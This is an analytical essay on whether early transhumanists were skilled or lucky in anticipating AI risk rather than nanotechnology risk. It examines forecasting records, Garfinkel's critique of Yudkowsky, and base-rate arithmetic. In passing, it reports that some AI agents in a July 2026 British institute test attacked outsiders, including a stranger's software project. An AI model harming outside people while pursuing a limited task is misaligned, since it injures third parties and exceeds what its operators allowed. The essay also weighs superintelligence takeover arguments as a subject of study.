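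Assemblers also looked like a technology that could produce all the others. In Drexler's early account, they could build a vast range of things, including computers powerful enough to reach AI by brute force. A problem-solving machine could supply the designs that assemblers needed, but it would need some way to build them. In the 1990s, nobody could be sure whether assemblers or such a machine would be harder to develop.

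In 2018 Drexler raised a different difficulty, arguing that the usual definition of superintelligence, a system that outperforms any person at any task, does not distinguish learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because the child can learn, and an expert intelligent because the expert can already do difficult things. He expected piecemeal progress to produce a growing collection of services, including one that develops new services. That collection could in principle invent everything Good's machine could, without any single system that had plans for the world. He gave the example of a translation program with better knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives than any person has, but which only translates text.

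If Drexler is right, AI is still the top priority because it is so general, but people should worry more about human decision makers who use it than about AI systems acting by themselves. He saw the danger from nanotechnology in a similar way.

The evidence for Drexler's view is mixed. Companies do sell AI as services, and they use it for a growing share of their own research. They also sell agents, which he expected to be useful products that pursue limited tasks with limited goals. But some agents in the British institute's July 2026 test attacked outsiders even though their task was limited.

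### Who was early, and who changed their minds

The people who most clearly saw AI coming are mostly not the people who most clearly gave up on nanotechnology. Defenders often credit the worriers with both and conclude that they must be good judges, treating foresight about AI as proof of responsiveness on nanotechnology, or the reverse.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom have the best claim to foresight, since both were arguing by 2003 that the design of the first superintelligence could decide humanity's future. Den Otter had already ranked superintelligence as a worse danger than nanotechnology in 1999, but an early correct ranking is only as impressive as the reasoning behind it, and given his plan to move to Mars, hardly anyone would now trust his forecasts because he got this one right.

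The Oxford participants of 2008 showed some foresight compared with the panel of AI researchers that met at about the same time. But they did not foresee which of their two main fears, molecular nanotechnology and AI, would matter more, since they ranked them as equal extinction risks.

Responsiveness to evidence is easiest to see in people who began as sceptics. The AI researchers whom Selman described changed their minds when machines began to see. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, at first publicly dismissed the risk from AI, but later took it seriously and explained in writing why he had been slow to do so. Garfinkel counted this as a reason to trust Karnofsky's later judgement. People who were convinced from the start have had no such chance to show an open mind about AI, because the evidence has mostly supported their view. When MIRI reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4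 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, the surprise strengthened a view they already held.

To show both abilities, a person would need to have ranked AI first before about 2012 and to have lowered a definite estimate for nanotechnology, giving reasons in each case. Bostrom comes closest, but his record is much clearer on AI than on nanotechnology. Even in his case we can look at only one history, and Ngo acknowledged that a single run of events is a very noisy test of anyone's advice. Ngo thought that looking at people's reasoning and their other predictions could help distinguish good judgment from luck.

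## The case that they were lucky

The extropians of the 1990s looked forward to assemblers, uploaded minds, indefinite lifespans, settlements in space and superhuman AI, many of them within a few decades. Thirty years later, AI is the one that governments worry about, and it is what people remember the extropians for. A sceptic can argue that this took no good judgement, since the extropians expected every technology to advance very quickly and computing happened to be the field that did.

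Yudkowsky and Joy both wrongly expected nanotechnology to arrive before AI, which supports the sceptic. Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by about 2010 and didn't expect AI until 2020. Joy expected assemblers about ten years before intelligent robots.

Some extropians noticed the pattern early. In 2001, in *Volunteers search extropian archives for bad predictions?*, Greg Burch reviewed the forecasts he had made three years earlier for 2000 to 2015. He found that he had been too optimistic about space, a little too conservative about computers and "spot-on" about medicine. He was grading a fifteen-year forecast in its second year, so his medical score especially is very weak evidence. But overestimating progress in space and slightly underestimating it in computers is what the sceptic would predict.

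### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

Ben Garfinkel made a related case in 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the post Ngo was answering when he defended people with mixed records. Garfinkel compared Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction of assemblers by 2010 with his later near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. Both times, Yudkowsky expected a new technology to arrive soon and suddenly and to cause extinction by default, and he was far more confident of this than most people who had thought about it. If the same way of thinking produced both forecasts and the first was badly wrong, readers have a reason to discount the second.

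Garfinkel thought AI might well deserve more attention than any other existential risk, and objected only to giving Yudkowsky's estimates special weight.

Garfinkel also found misjudgments in Yudkowsky's work on AI itself, including the Singularity Institute's forecast that it would build its own AI around 2008 or 2010. To help build it, the institute sponsored a programming language called Flare, which would, according to its 2001 documentation, solve problems that no other language realistically could. By 2005 Yudkowsky was writing that his latest theory might let a project manage with fewer people, provided they were brilliant. Garfinkel said he had only skimmed some of this work, but he knew of no promising later research that built on it.

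In 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, the economist from the extropian list, about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team that has a deep insight and writes a program clever enough to rewrite itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. Garfinkel judged that the following decade fitted Hanson's view better, although Hanson had not foreseen deep learning either.

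Yudkowsky picked the right technology but had a mostly wrong picture of how people would build it, and this supports the luck argument more than the missed dates do. Someone who reaches the right answer by a wrong route has got there partly by chance. How much chance contributed depends on whether the danger follows from that picture. Garfinkel thought the early arguments relied heavily on a very sudden takeoff, and that many researchers had since stopped finding this convincing. A commenter who defended Yudkowsky denied that suddenness was ever a necessary premise. The commenter has a point about the claim that a machine's goals may differ from its makers', which holds at any speed. But a slow takeoff gives people time to notice and correct mistakes, and Yudkowsky's high estimates of doom allowed little chance of that.

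Nanotechnology was also still part of Yudkowsky's AI forecast. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that once an AI had the relevant nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. That is close to what Drexler's factories would give. Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings, which would take a little under eight days at the rate in *Nanosystems*, one doubling every 10,000 seconds. Yudkowsky may or may not have done this calculation, but nine years after his nanotechnology forecast he was still relying on machines that nobody had built working about as fast as Drexler had hoped.

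### "About twenty at the time"

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was about twenty when he finished the 1999 essay. One commenter compared quoting it to digging up somebody's school essays. Yudkowsky has also disowned the work, telling readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name. The same commenter pointed out that the institute had called its AI date only a guess and had made it depend on funding.

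Garfinkel had expected the objection about age and granted that using the essay might be unfair. He used it anyway because Yudkowsky had thought hard about nanotechnology and was already active among the people who discussed it, and because nobody could tell when Yudkowsky had dropped the belief. He added that twenty is not all that young, since he knew many people in their early twenties and expected how they thought then to predict their later work fairly well.

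Youth is also a poor explanation because older people made the same mistake. Drexler was about forty when *Wired* quoted his date of 2015 for nanotechnology, and Joy was in his mid-forties when he called assemblers quite likely by 2020. Yudkowsky was already in his late twenties when he debated Hanson.

Yudkowsky deserves credit for disowning the forecast if he also worked out what had gone wrong with it. Garfinkel looked for a post in which Yudkowsky explained what he had learned from years of expecting extinction by nanotechnology, and didn't find one. A commenter offered a passage from one of Yudkowsky's later dialogues. In it, Yudkowsky attributes the 1999 dates to "a certain teenaged futurist", accepts that the example is relevant, and says that almost nobody at the time put probability distributions on such forecasts.

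That is an admission of error, but the excuse is weak. According to Reboil's *Extropy*, the eighth issue of the extropians' magazine, which closed in 1996, included an article by Hanson on "idea futures", a scheme for betting on disputed claims to encourage an honest consensus. The passage is also mostly about how to express a forecast. It doesn't explain why assemblers had looked so close, and a reader would need to know that to judge whether he could be making the same mistake about AI.

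Garfinkel himself called the examples cherry-picked in the heading above them. He wrote that a full survey would surely give a better impression, and put the chance that he would eventually want to correct something in the post at about 50%. A selected list can show that Yudkowsky has made confident mistakes about dangerous technology, but not how often he makes them or whether he makes more than other people who predict as much.

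*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reduces this problem by reviewing a single document, the record of their debate and its sequels from 2008 to 2013. It considers only claims on which strong evidence now exists, and uses each man as the other's baseline. That is a fairer test, though a debate about AI is weak evidence of how either would have done on nanotechnology.

### Seven forecasts from 1995

A less selective test comes from "Future Forecasts", which the extropians' own magazine, *Extropy*, published in 1995. Seven people estimated when various technologies would arrive, and nobody picked their forecasts afterwards for having failed. According to Reboil, the seven were the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the cryonicist Stephen Bridge, Eric Drexler, the futurist FM-2030, the computer scientists Mark Miller and Nick Szabo, and Max More, who edited the magazine.

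In 2023 Maxwell Tabarrok revisited these predictions in one of the two pieces introduced in his *A Double Feature on The Extropians*. The questions included when people would have indefinite biological lifespans and when there would be "reproducing asteroid eaters". Drexler reportedly did worst of the seven. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *How and why to read Drexler on AI* summarises his forecasts for 2026 as complete assemblers, the revival of people in cryonic suspension, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. None of this has happened. The last item may be a mistake for somewhere closer, since the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away.

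Drexler's last place counts against his dates, but the ranking rewards general caution and doesn't show who could tell a promising technology from a hopeless one. When a technology hasn't arrived, whoever gave the latest date comes closest, so a person could win on questions like these by answering "2100" to everything. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was among the seven forecasters, and the forecasts were about when technologies would arrive, not how dangerous they would be.

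In the same discussion, another reader defended Drexler, arguing that if all these things happened within the next thirty years, he would have been wrong only by a factor of two, which would be mostly a win. The critic promised to eat a hat if more than one of them happened. An error of that size might seem small to a historian of technology, but it would have mattered a great deal to someone deciding in 1999 whether to rush towards superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived.

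Drexler also correctly predicted in *Engines of Creation* that a worldwide hypertext system would be available within a decade. The World Wide Web appeared about five years later. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalls that hardly anyone imagined such a system when Drexler made the prediction.

Other extropians did well in the same area. *Extropy* published Hal Finney on electronic cash, Szabo on smart contracts (agreements that a computer program carries out), and a seven-part series on "neurocomputing". The series, much of it about neural networks, began while most AI researchers still preferred other methods. Finney and Szabo were later often suspected of being Bitcoin's inventor. AI was therefore one of several successes, but all of them were in computing, and the magazine's hopes for nanotechnology, life extension and space mostly came to nothing.

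An extropian could say that the extropians judged computing's prospects most accurately because they knew the field best, as several of them were programmers. A sceptic could answer that they didn't express more confidence in their predictions about computing than in those about the other technologies. At least Yudkowsky and Joy didn't, since both expected assemblers before AI.

### Always about twenty years away

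Some people have suspected that forecasters of this kind choose the dates they want. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks on a 1993 talk he heard by Pattie Maes, who had worked with him at MIT. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to download their minds into computers, and plotted them against the years the predictors would turn seventy. The years matched in every case.

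Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a version of this story for AI in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used a database of past predictions that Singularity Institute researchers had assembled from the literature, 95 of which gave a usable date for AI. They found no support for the idea that people predict AI just before their own deaths, but they did find evidence for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Expert forecasts also varied widely, and looked no different from those of non-experts or from older forecasts that had already failed.

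If people in every decade say AI is "about twenty years" away, the ones who happen to say it twenty years before it arrives will look prescient. In 1965 Herbert Simon forecast AI in twenty years. In 1999 Yudkowsky's most realistic date was 21 years away, and the middle of the range that Bostrom gave in 1997 was 17 years away. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's dates turned out much closer to the truth than Simon's, but all three men made roughly the same forecast. *Futurism's Track Record* recommends broad confidence intervals for the timing of innovations, which would have made the later forecasts look less prescient but given donors a better idea of how much anyone knew.

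This removes most of the credit for timing, but it leaves alone the claim that AI would be dangerous whenever it came.

Futurists' overall records suggest how impressive a correct prediction should be. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel listed the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the well-known names behind the extropian movement. Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for 2019, which volunteers assessed. According to a reader's summary posted under *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), they rated about half false, 15% weakly false, about 12% weakly true and about 12% true, and could not decide on the rest. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, an earlier assessment, warned that a vague prediction's score depends on how charitably the reader interprets it.

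Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them himself. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* gives the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3% and reports that the trend-watcher John Naisbitt was too vague to score. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* on his blog Cold Takes, reached a more favorable verdict using the predictions of famous science fiction writers. He judged about half of Isaac Asimov's predictions right, many of them far from obvious, and closer to 35% of Robert Heinlein's. He also thought the comparison was unfair to current AI forecasts, which he considered much more careful.

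These percentages are hard to compare, because a person who makes safe predictions will be right more often. Still, even at Kurzweil's success rate, a long list of bold forecasts will include some successes, and a reader who hears only about those will overrate the forecaster.

### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder's centre gave the nanotechnology warning most like modern warnings about AI. In about 2005 it expected molecular manufacturing within ten years. It feared an arms race between states and misuse by rogue groups, and pointed out that military nanobots would not stop at a border. It wanted severe international restrictions and a single international body in charge of development.

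The physicist who writes as titotal considers the alarm over nanotechnology in those years a false alarm and the closest match for current fears about AI. In titotal's view, some believers, such as Drexler and Yudkowsky, moved on to AI and kept exactly the same language. Titotal concludes only that a similar panic happened before and came to nothing, not that AI will turn out the same way.

The resemblance is real, but similar wording is weak evidence. People who fear a powerful military technology tend to talk about races, rogue users and international control, whether or not their fears prove correct. In 1946, American officials who feared a nuclear arms race proposed that an international authority control atomic energy, and the race came.

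The centre's date was wrong, as ten years passed and there were no factories. Its warnings about what states would do with such factories remain untested, because no state has had one. Sceptics about AI can no longer tell people who expected very capable machines that the technology won't arrive in time to matter, so they must argue that those people are wrong about the danger.

The charge of repeating old language also fits Yudkowsky better than Drexler. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as central to Drexler's current thinking, which is consistent with his picture of AI as a collection of services. Drexler's 1995 forecasts may have been the worst of the seven, but he didn't simply replace "assembler" with "AI".

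### Who gets asked

If assemblers had worked and neural networks had stalled, governments would now be consulting Phoenix and Treder, and journalists would be quoting Yudkowsky's 1999 messages as a prophecy of nanotechnological war. The Singularity Institute's plan to build an AI would be a minor curiosity. The same small circle would look just as far-sighted as it does now, but for different things its members had written.

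The sceptic distrusts the circle's reputation because the circle had more than one candidate for the technology that would change everything, and people judge it by the one that succeeded. Newcomers to AI safety know Yudkowsky and Bostrom as thinkers about AI and may never learn what else they expected. Garfinkel was especially worried about newcomers, and described the forecasts he had collected as underappreciated. Such forecasts were also hard to find. Even in 2001, an extropian who tried to search the list's archive for bad predictions gave up because the search took too long.

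The surveys also make the old worry about nanotechnology look more thoroughly abandoned than it may be. The large forecasting tournament of 2022 omitted nanotechnology from its main questions, so forecasters who still consider it a serious threat have few chances to estimate the risk, and reports of what experts fear leave it out.

Drexler is a partial exception. He shows that a person can keep an audience after a failed forecast, but he kept much of his by talking about AI, and people now seek out his opinions mostly on that subject. The essay recommending his work is by someone who has read him for more than a decade and finds many other visions of the future hollow by comparison. The commenter who brought up the 1995 forecasts asked why anyone should care what he predicts now. Another reader answered that he has almost entirely stopped giving dates, and that people should read him to imagine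 what is possible.

Selective memory can inflate a person's reputation, but it doesn't turn a correct argument into a lucky guess. If assemblers had worked, Bostrom's reasons for fearing a superintelligence with badly chosen goals would be less famous but just as strong. Critics can be selective too. Garfinkel chose his examples to make Yudkowsky look less reliable, and a reader who knew only those examples would underrate him. A fair count would need a full list of past warnings about new technology, with the reasons people gave at the time, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

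### One ideology, two worries

Some critics think both worries came from a single ideology and distrust them for that reason. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker treats hope for a technological singularity, plans to settle space and fear of hostile superintelligence as parts of one faith in salvation through technology, which also suits the interests of very rich men.

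Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes a similar case from the arts and humanities. He describes a "techno-utopian complex" that combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of well-being, and strong longtermism, which prioritizes the very distant future. He thinks that science fiction and the technology industry's interests sustain this complex, and that existential risk scholars would rather contemplate AI than calamities for which there is abundant evidence.

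These critics are right about the common origin, and outsiders should not count the two worries as independent warnings.

Whether the origin also counts against the truth of either worry depends on what other evidence there is. In 2000 an outsider who wondered how soon assemblers or AI would arrive had little except the believers' own judgement. If their ideology would have led them to say "soon" whatever the facts were, their prediction was no evidence that the technology was near or that it was far away. Once there are machines to test, the outsider can look at the test results instead. If an AI agent attacks a stranger's software project, that is evidence regardless of whether the person who first predicted such behaviour also hoped to live forever.

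Ideology has more influence on what people count as a catastrophe. Grba objects that Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes failure to reach technological maturity, and so puts a fair and sustainable future without much new technology in the same class as a nuclear holocaust. Someone who doesn't share Bostrom's transhumanist hopes can reasonably reject that definition and still object to an AI killing everyone.

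Grba also raises objections that don't depend on who started the debate. He sees no reason to believe that software designed to pursue a fixed goal could come up with the idea of domination by itself and adopt it as its purpose. Bostrom would answer that the machine only needs to find power useful for the goal it already has. The history of the extropian list can't settle this disagreement about how machines would behave.

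The shared ideology also does not explain why the worry about nanotechnology faded. Bostrom and Yudkowsky still hoped for a transformed future when they gave nanotechnology less space. If the ideology alone could sustain a fear, they would have kept listing both nanotechnology and AI as risks.

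## What one success from a list of worries can show

Someone who lists enough dangerous technologies will probably see one arrive. So whether the early transhumanists showed skill in anticipating AI depends on how long their list was, how likely each technology was to arrive, and how clearly they had singled out AI beforehand. Nobody knows any of these exactly, but rough estimates are enough to show which matter most.

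### What counts as a hit

A worry about a technology can come true in three senses: the technology arrives, it behaves dangerously, or it causes the catastrophe people feared.

The AI that early transhumanists worried about has only partly arrived. Machines can now do much of the intellectual work people do, but the worry was superintelligence, and no released system yet greatly exceeds people in nearly every field. AI has also behaved dangerously on a small scale, most clearly when agents attacked outsiders during the British institute's July 2026 test, but it has not caused the feared catastrophe. Molecular nanotechnology has not arrived, so nobody knows whether it would prove dangerous on a small scale or cause a catastrophe.

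Each sense tests a different claim. The arrival of capable machines tests a forecast about technology, and enthusiasts such as Herbert Simon and Ray Kurzweil made that forecast too, so they can claim as much credit as the worriers. Dangerous behaviour is a better test of the worriers, because they said a machine might pursue its goal in ways its makers didn't want. Only the catastrophe would test their estimates of the risk directly, and even that is a weak test, because someone who gives a disaster a 5% chance by 2100 already expects it not to happen by then.

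### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a person lists six technologies, each with an independent 10% chance of arriving within some period. The chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. With ten technologies, it is about 65%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how easily a list can include a success even if the person who wrote it had no foresight.

The technologies on a real list affect one another. At the extreme, all of them might arrive if one premise is true, for example that technological progress is about to speed up enormously, and none if it is false. If that premise has a 10% chance of being true, the chance of at least one success is also 10%, however long the list is. But AI and assemblers did not arrive together, as they should have in that case.

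Something in between is more realistic. If the premise has a 50% chance of being true, and each of the six technologies then has an independent 20% chance of success, each still has a 10% chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is 37%.

The 2008 Oxford survey could show how far its respondents treated their worries as connected. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers separately for each disaster, so a reader can't tell whether the people who gave a high estimate for AI also gave one for nanotechnology. The original answer sheets would settle that, if anyone kept them, but they wouldn't show whether the technologies themselves were linked.

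### From a hit to an opinion about skill

A judge who names a favourite from the list takes more of a risk than one who only writes the list. Suppose that one of six technologies will arrive and that 20% of judges are skilled. Suppose a skilled judge picks the right technology half the time, and an unskilled judge picks it one time in six. Out of 300 judges, 60 are skilled, and 30 of those pick correctly. Of the 240 others, 40 pick correctly. So 30 of the 70 successful judges are skilled, or 43%.

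One success therefore roughly doubles the probability that a judge is skilled, but the judge is still more likely to have guessed. A failure lowers the probability to 13%, because 30 of the 230 judges who pick wrongly are skilled.

To apply this to real people, we have to decide what each of them picked. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among sudden disasters and superintelligence fourth. On a strict reading he picked wrongly, which lowers his figure from 20% to 13%. That seems harsh, since he recommended work on superintelligence in the same paper. Yudkowsky had picked AI by 2003, which raises his figure to 43%. But in 1999 he had picked nanotechnology as the most likely killer, and if the two picks count as separate tests, his figure is 31%.

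LessWrong readers also put another risk ahead of AI. In the site's *2011 Survey Results*, 17.8% of the 1,090 respondents chose an engineered pandemic as the risk they feared most, and 16.5% chose unfriendly AI. So the same success can make the worriers' judgment look better or worse than before, depending on which people we count as worriers.

Historians could settle part of this by collecting every dated ranking of dangers from the extropian list and related publications before 2003, including rankings by people who never became famous. Yudkowsky's choice would be weak evidence about him in particular if most people who ranked the dangers had also put AI first, and stronger evidence if hardly anyone had.

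### The Oxford survey as a set of bets

The Oxford respondents gave each danger its own probability, so we can estimate how much of their worry they placed on AI. Their eight median estimates for human extinction add up to 17.6%, and AI's 5% is about 28% of that. Someone with no idea which danger mattered would give each of the eight an equal share, 12.5% of the total.

The respondents thus put about 2.3 times as much weight on AI as someone who spread it evenly across the list. If we treat these shares as the chance of picking AI, the probability that the group was skilled rises from 20% to about 36%. But the respondents gave nanotechnology weapons the same 28%, so they would have looked just as skilled if assemblers had arrived and AI had not.

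The calculation is also sensitive to how the rows are grouped, because they overlap. Deaths in nuclear wars also count as deaths in wars, and someone could use nanotechnology weapons or an engineered disease in a war. Combining the two rows for war, the two for nanotechnology and the two for pandemics leaves five rows. AI's share is then 30%, but an equal share is 20%, so the group's probability of skill rises only to 27%.

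Lengthening the list moves the result the other way. Sandberg and Bostrom invited respondents to add dangers of their own and received about a dozen suggestions, including a totalitarian world government, contamination brought back by space probes and "degradation of quality assurance". If all of these belong on the list, and the respondents would have given them almost no chance of causing extinction, an equal share falls to 5% and the probability of skill rises to 59%. Adding far-fetched dangers therefore makes the respondents appear more skilled without any change in their opinion of AI.

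A fairer list would come from people with no stake in the answer. Researchers could collect the future dangers that insurers, government planners and scientific academies were discussing between about 1995 and 2005, and keep those that several groups named independently. They would need to settle the list, including which entries to combine, before calculating anyone's score.

The survey can also be tested against actual catastrophes. Apart from war, the only one of its eight listed risks that has since killed a million people is a pandemic, Covid-19. The median respondent had given a natural pandemic of that size a 60% chance by 2100, an engineered one 30%, and an AI-caused disaster of that size 10%, but expecting a pandemic takes no unusual foresight.

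### When a famous success is a bad sign

People usually look up old warnings after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a statistical paper, points out that if people judge forecasters only then, the best strategy is to always predict calamity. An honest forecaster who correctly gives each of twenty disasters a 5% chance should expect about one to happen, and anyone who looks only at that one will think 5% was foolishly low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) finds that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation in this way.

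In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters to show that a correct prediction of an extreme event can even be a sign of poor judgement. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme events are rare, so people who take all the evidence into account seldom predict them, whereas people who overreact to a few signals predict them often.

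Suppose one technology in ten arrives on time. A bold forecaster predicts 90% of the arrivals but also wrongly predicts that 80% of the rest will arrive. A careful forecaster predicts 40% of the arrivals and wrongly predicts 5% of the rest. Anyone who looks only at the technologies that arrived will prefer the bold forecaster. But across all the technologies, about 11% of the bold forecaster's predictions come true, compared with 47% of the careful one's.

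This fits the extropians' predicted dates well, since they expected almost everything soon, but it fits the Oxford respondents much less well, because a 5% chance of AI causing extinction is hardly an extreme prediction.

To test for overreaction, a historian would need to count the failures among all the dated predictions a person made about any technology, including the dull ones. Garfinkel's hand-picked list of Yudkowsky's errors can't be used for this, and neither could a list of his successes.

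### How often futurists are right

The 10% in the earlier calculations was arbitrary. The records of past futurists might supply a better figure, but Karnofsky and Dan Luu, who have studied them most closely, disagree about what they show.

Karnofsky asked Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction. Of Asimov's predictions for thirty or more years ahead, 23 were right, 29 were wrong and 14 were ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky excluded those 14 and calculated that Asimov was right 44% of the time. Of the predictions that scorers considered difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got one of 17.

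Luu thinks Karnofsky scores too generously, and would count a near miss as a miss. Counting all 14 unclear cases as misses lowers Asimov's score to 35%. But most of the disagreement comes from Luu scoring a different set of futurists. The best of those with enough clear predictions was right about 10% of the time, and Kurzweil was right on four out of 59.

They also read the same assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 differently. Karnofsky used the share of all the volunteers' ratings in each category, 12% of which were "true". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three of the 105 came out as true. Luu's method better measures how many predictions came true, because the volunteers could skip questions, so some predictions got more ratings than others. The four that Luu counted as successes were mostly safe predictions, such as the continued use of cochlear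 implants.

If each of six independent predictions has Kurzweil's 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 35%. At Asimov's 44%, it is 97%. So if Karnofsky's kinder view of futurists is right, one success is less impressive, because almost anyone with such a list would have had one. His view gives more reason to listen to futurists in general, but less reason to single out the extropians.

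Neither figure applies directly to predictions about AI and assemblers. Many of the scored predictions were about small changes. For example, Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that phones would have screens for reading documents, which is a much smaller change than superintelligence. A fair comparison would require raters who didn't know the authors to grade the difficulty of the extropians' predictions in the same way.

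Luu also looked at a few people with good records, including Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives in the 1990s. They knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes. Luu chose them from memory, so they may be the lucky few from a larger group, but a historian can check whether other people had the same habits. By this standard, Yudkowsky's essays on his early errors count in his favour on AI but not on nanotechnology.

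### How often alarms are right

Counting past inventions addresses danger more directly than counting forecasters. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. None of them did. Starting from a standard neutral assumption, he estimated the chance that the next such invention would do so as 1/(2 + 2*n*), where *n* is the number of threatening inventions so far.

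His estimates for the fifty years after an invention range from 0.6% to 6.3%, and almost all of that range comes from how the inventions are counted. The lower figure implies about 81 threatening inventions, because he counted them one by one. Grouping them into nine categories gives 5%. The survey's overlapping rows have the same problem. The lack of any extinction so far also rules out less than it seems to. If each of nine categories had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine, and if it had not survived, nobody would be here to count.

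Freitas-Groff also estimated how often inventions transform the world on the scale of writing or the Industrial Revolution. The rate was about 1.3% for historic inventions in general and 17.8% for those that would have looked potentially transformative beforehand. That suggests people can rule out many inventions just by asking what each might do. But he made the selection himself, knowing how the inventions had turned out. Somebody could repeat the selection using only predictions written when each invention was new.

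These estimates apply to inventions that exist, so they don't measure how likely assemblers were to be invented. He also makes other comparisons, including one with the effects of humans on other species. Across all of them, his estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six. The Oxford respondents' 5% is well within that range.

People who raise alarms have a better record in environmental and health regulation. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They confirmed only four as false alarms, among them the American swine flu scare of 1976 and the artificial sweetener saccharin. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

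The study, however, counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it and scientists later had high confidence that the risk did not exist. The worry about nanotechnology could not have qualified, because no government has restricted assemblers. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study used questionable criteria to call many highly uncertain risks "real". The 88 cases also came from critics' lists of supposed mistakes, not from a record of every warning, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which alarms prove false. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to choose a sample of warnings without knowing how any of them had turned out.

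### Whether money and careers followed the ranking

People can rank a risk highly without acting on it, so spending and careers may be better evidence of what they believed. Yudkowsky looks better on this measure because he worked on AI throughout. The Oxford institute looks less far-sighted because it did not hire its first technical AI safety researchers until 2011 and 2012.

Spending can also be a misleading measure of how much people fear a danger. The Singularity Institute's first budgets were for building a superintelligence, so it would be wrong to count that money as spending to prevent the danger. Similarly, some of the Oxford respondents wanted governments to avoid funding AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would have them first. Someone may also spend little on a danger they fear because they can't find anything useful to fund,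 as Open Philanthropy found with nanotechnology in 2015.

The relevant records probably still exist. American charities file annual tax returns that anyone can read, and universities keep grant records. An archivist could use them to divide each year's spending at the Singularity Institute, the Foresight Institute and the Oxford institute among building AI, making it safe, nanotechnology and everything else. Letters or minutes explaining the choices would help to distinguish those made out of fear from those made because an opportunity arose.

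People rarely act on a danger decades early. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for historical cases in which people had tackled a severe new danger long in advance, without much scientific support or any way to check their progress. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads. None was a clear example, though six deserved a closer look. None scored as high as the case of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who worked to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret before anyone had built a bomb.

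That makes the early work on AI safety unusual, but it doesn't show that the work was right. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which wrongly predicted mass famine in the 1970s, scored higher on these criteria than the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering.

### Whether outsiders did as well

If ten unconnected groups had each picked one technology at random from the same list of six, there would be an 84% chance that at least one picked AI. Later writers would study the foresight of any group that did and forget the rest. The extropians' success is therefore less impressive the more similar groups there were.

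Bill Joy, who named intelligent machines among his three dangers in 2000, did about as well as the Oxford respondents of 2008. But he had read Drexler and Moravec, so his list is not an independent comparison. Better comparisons would be lists written in the 1990s by science fiction clubs, military planners and environmental groups. Someone would have to find those lists, remove the names, and have people score them alongside the extropians' without knowing who wrote each one.

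Predictions of when AI will arrive seem unlikely to distinguish the worriers from anyone else. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares published forecasts from before and after 2000 and finds that they put AI about equally far in the future. It rejects Armstrong and Sotala's argument that new forecasts must be bad because they resemble those that have already failed. Forecasts with short deadlines fail first, so the failures are not a fair sample. But if forecasters had been learning from events, their answers would probably have changed more over the years.

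That has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year will say, every year until it arrives, that it has an even chance of arriving within about 23 years. That person would be reasonable, but would deserve no credit if AI did arrive 23 years after one of those forecasts.

The best recent comparison of insiders and outsiders comes from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did, while subject experts had given it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters.

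Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts did better on AI, where progress sped up, but worse on green technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. The AI and green technology experts were probably different people, but both sets of experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did.

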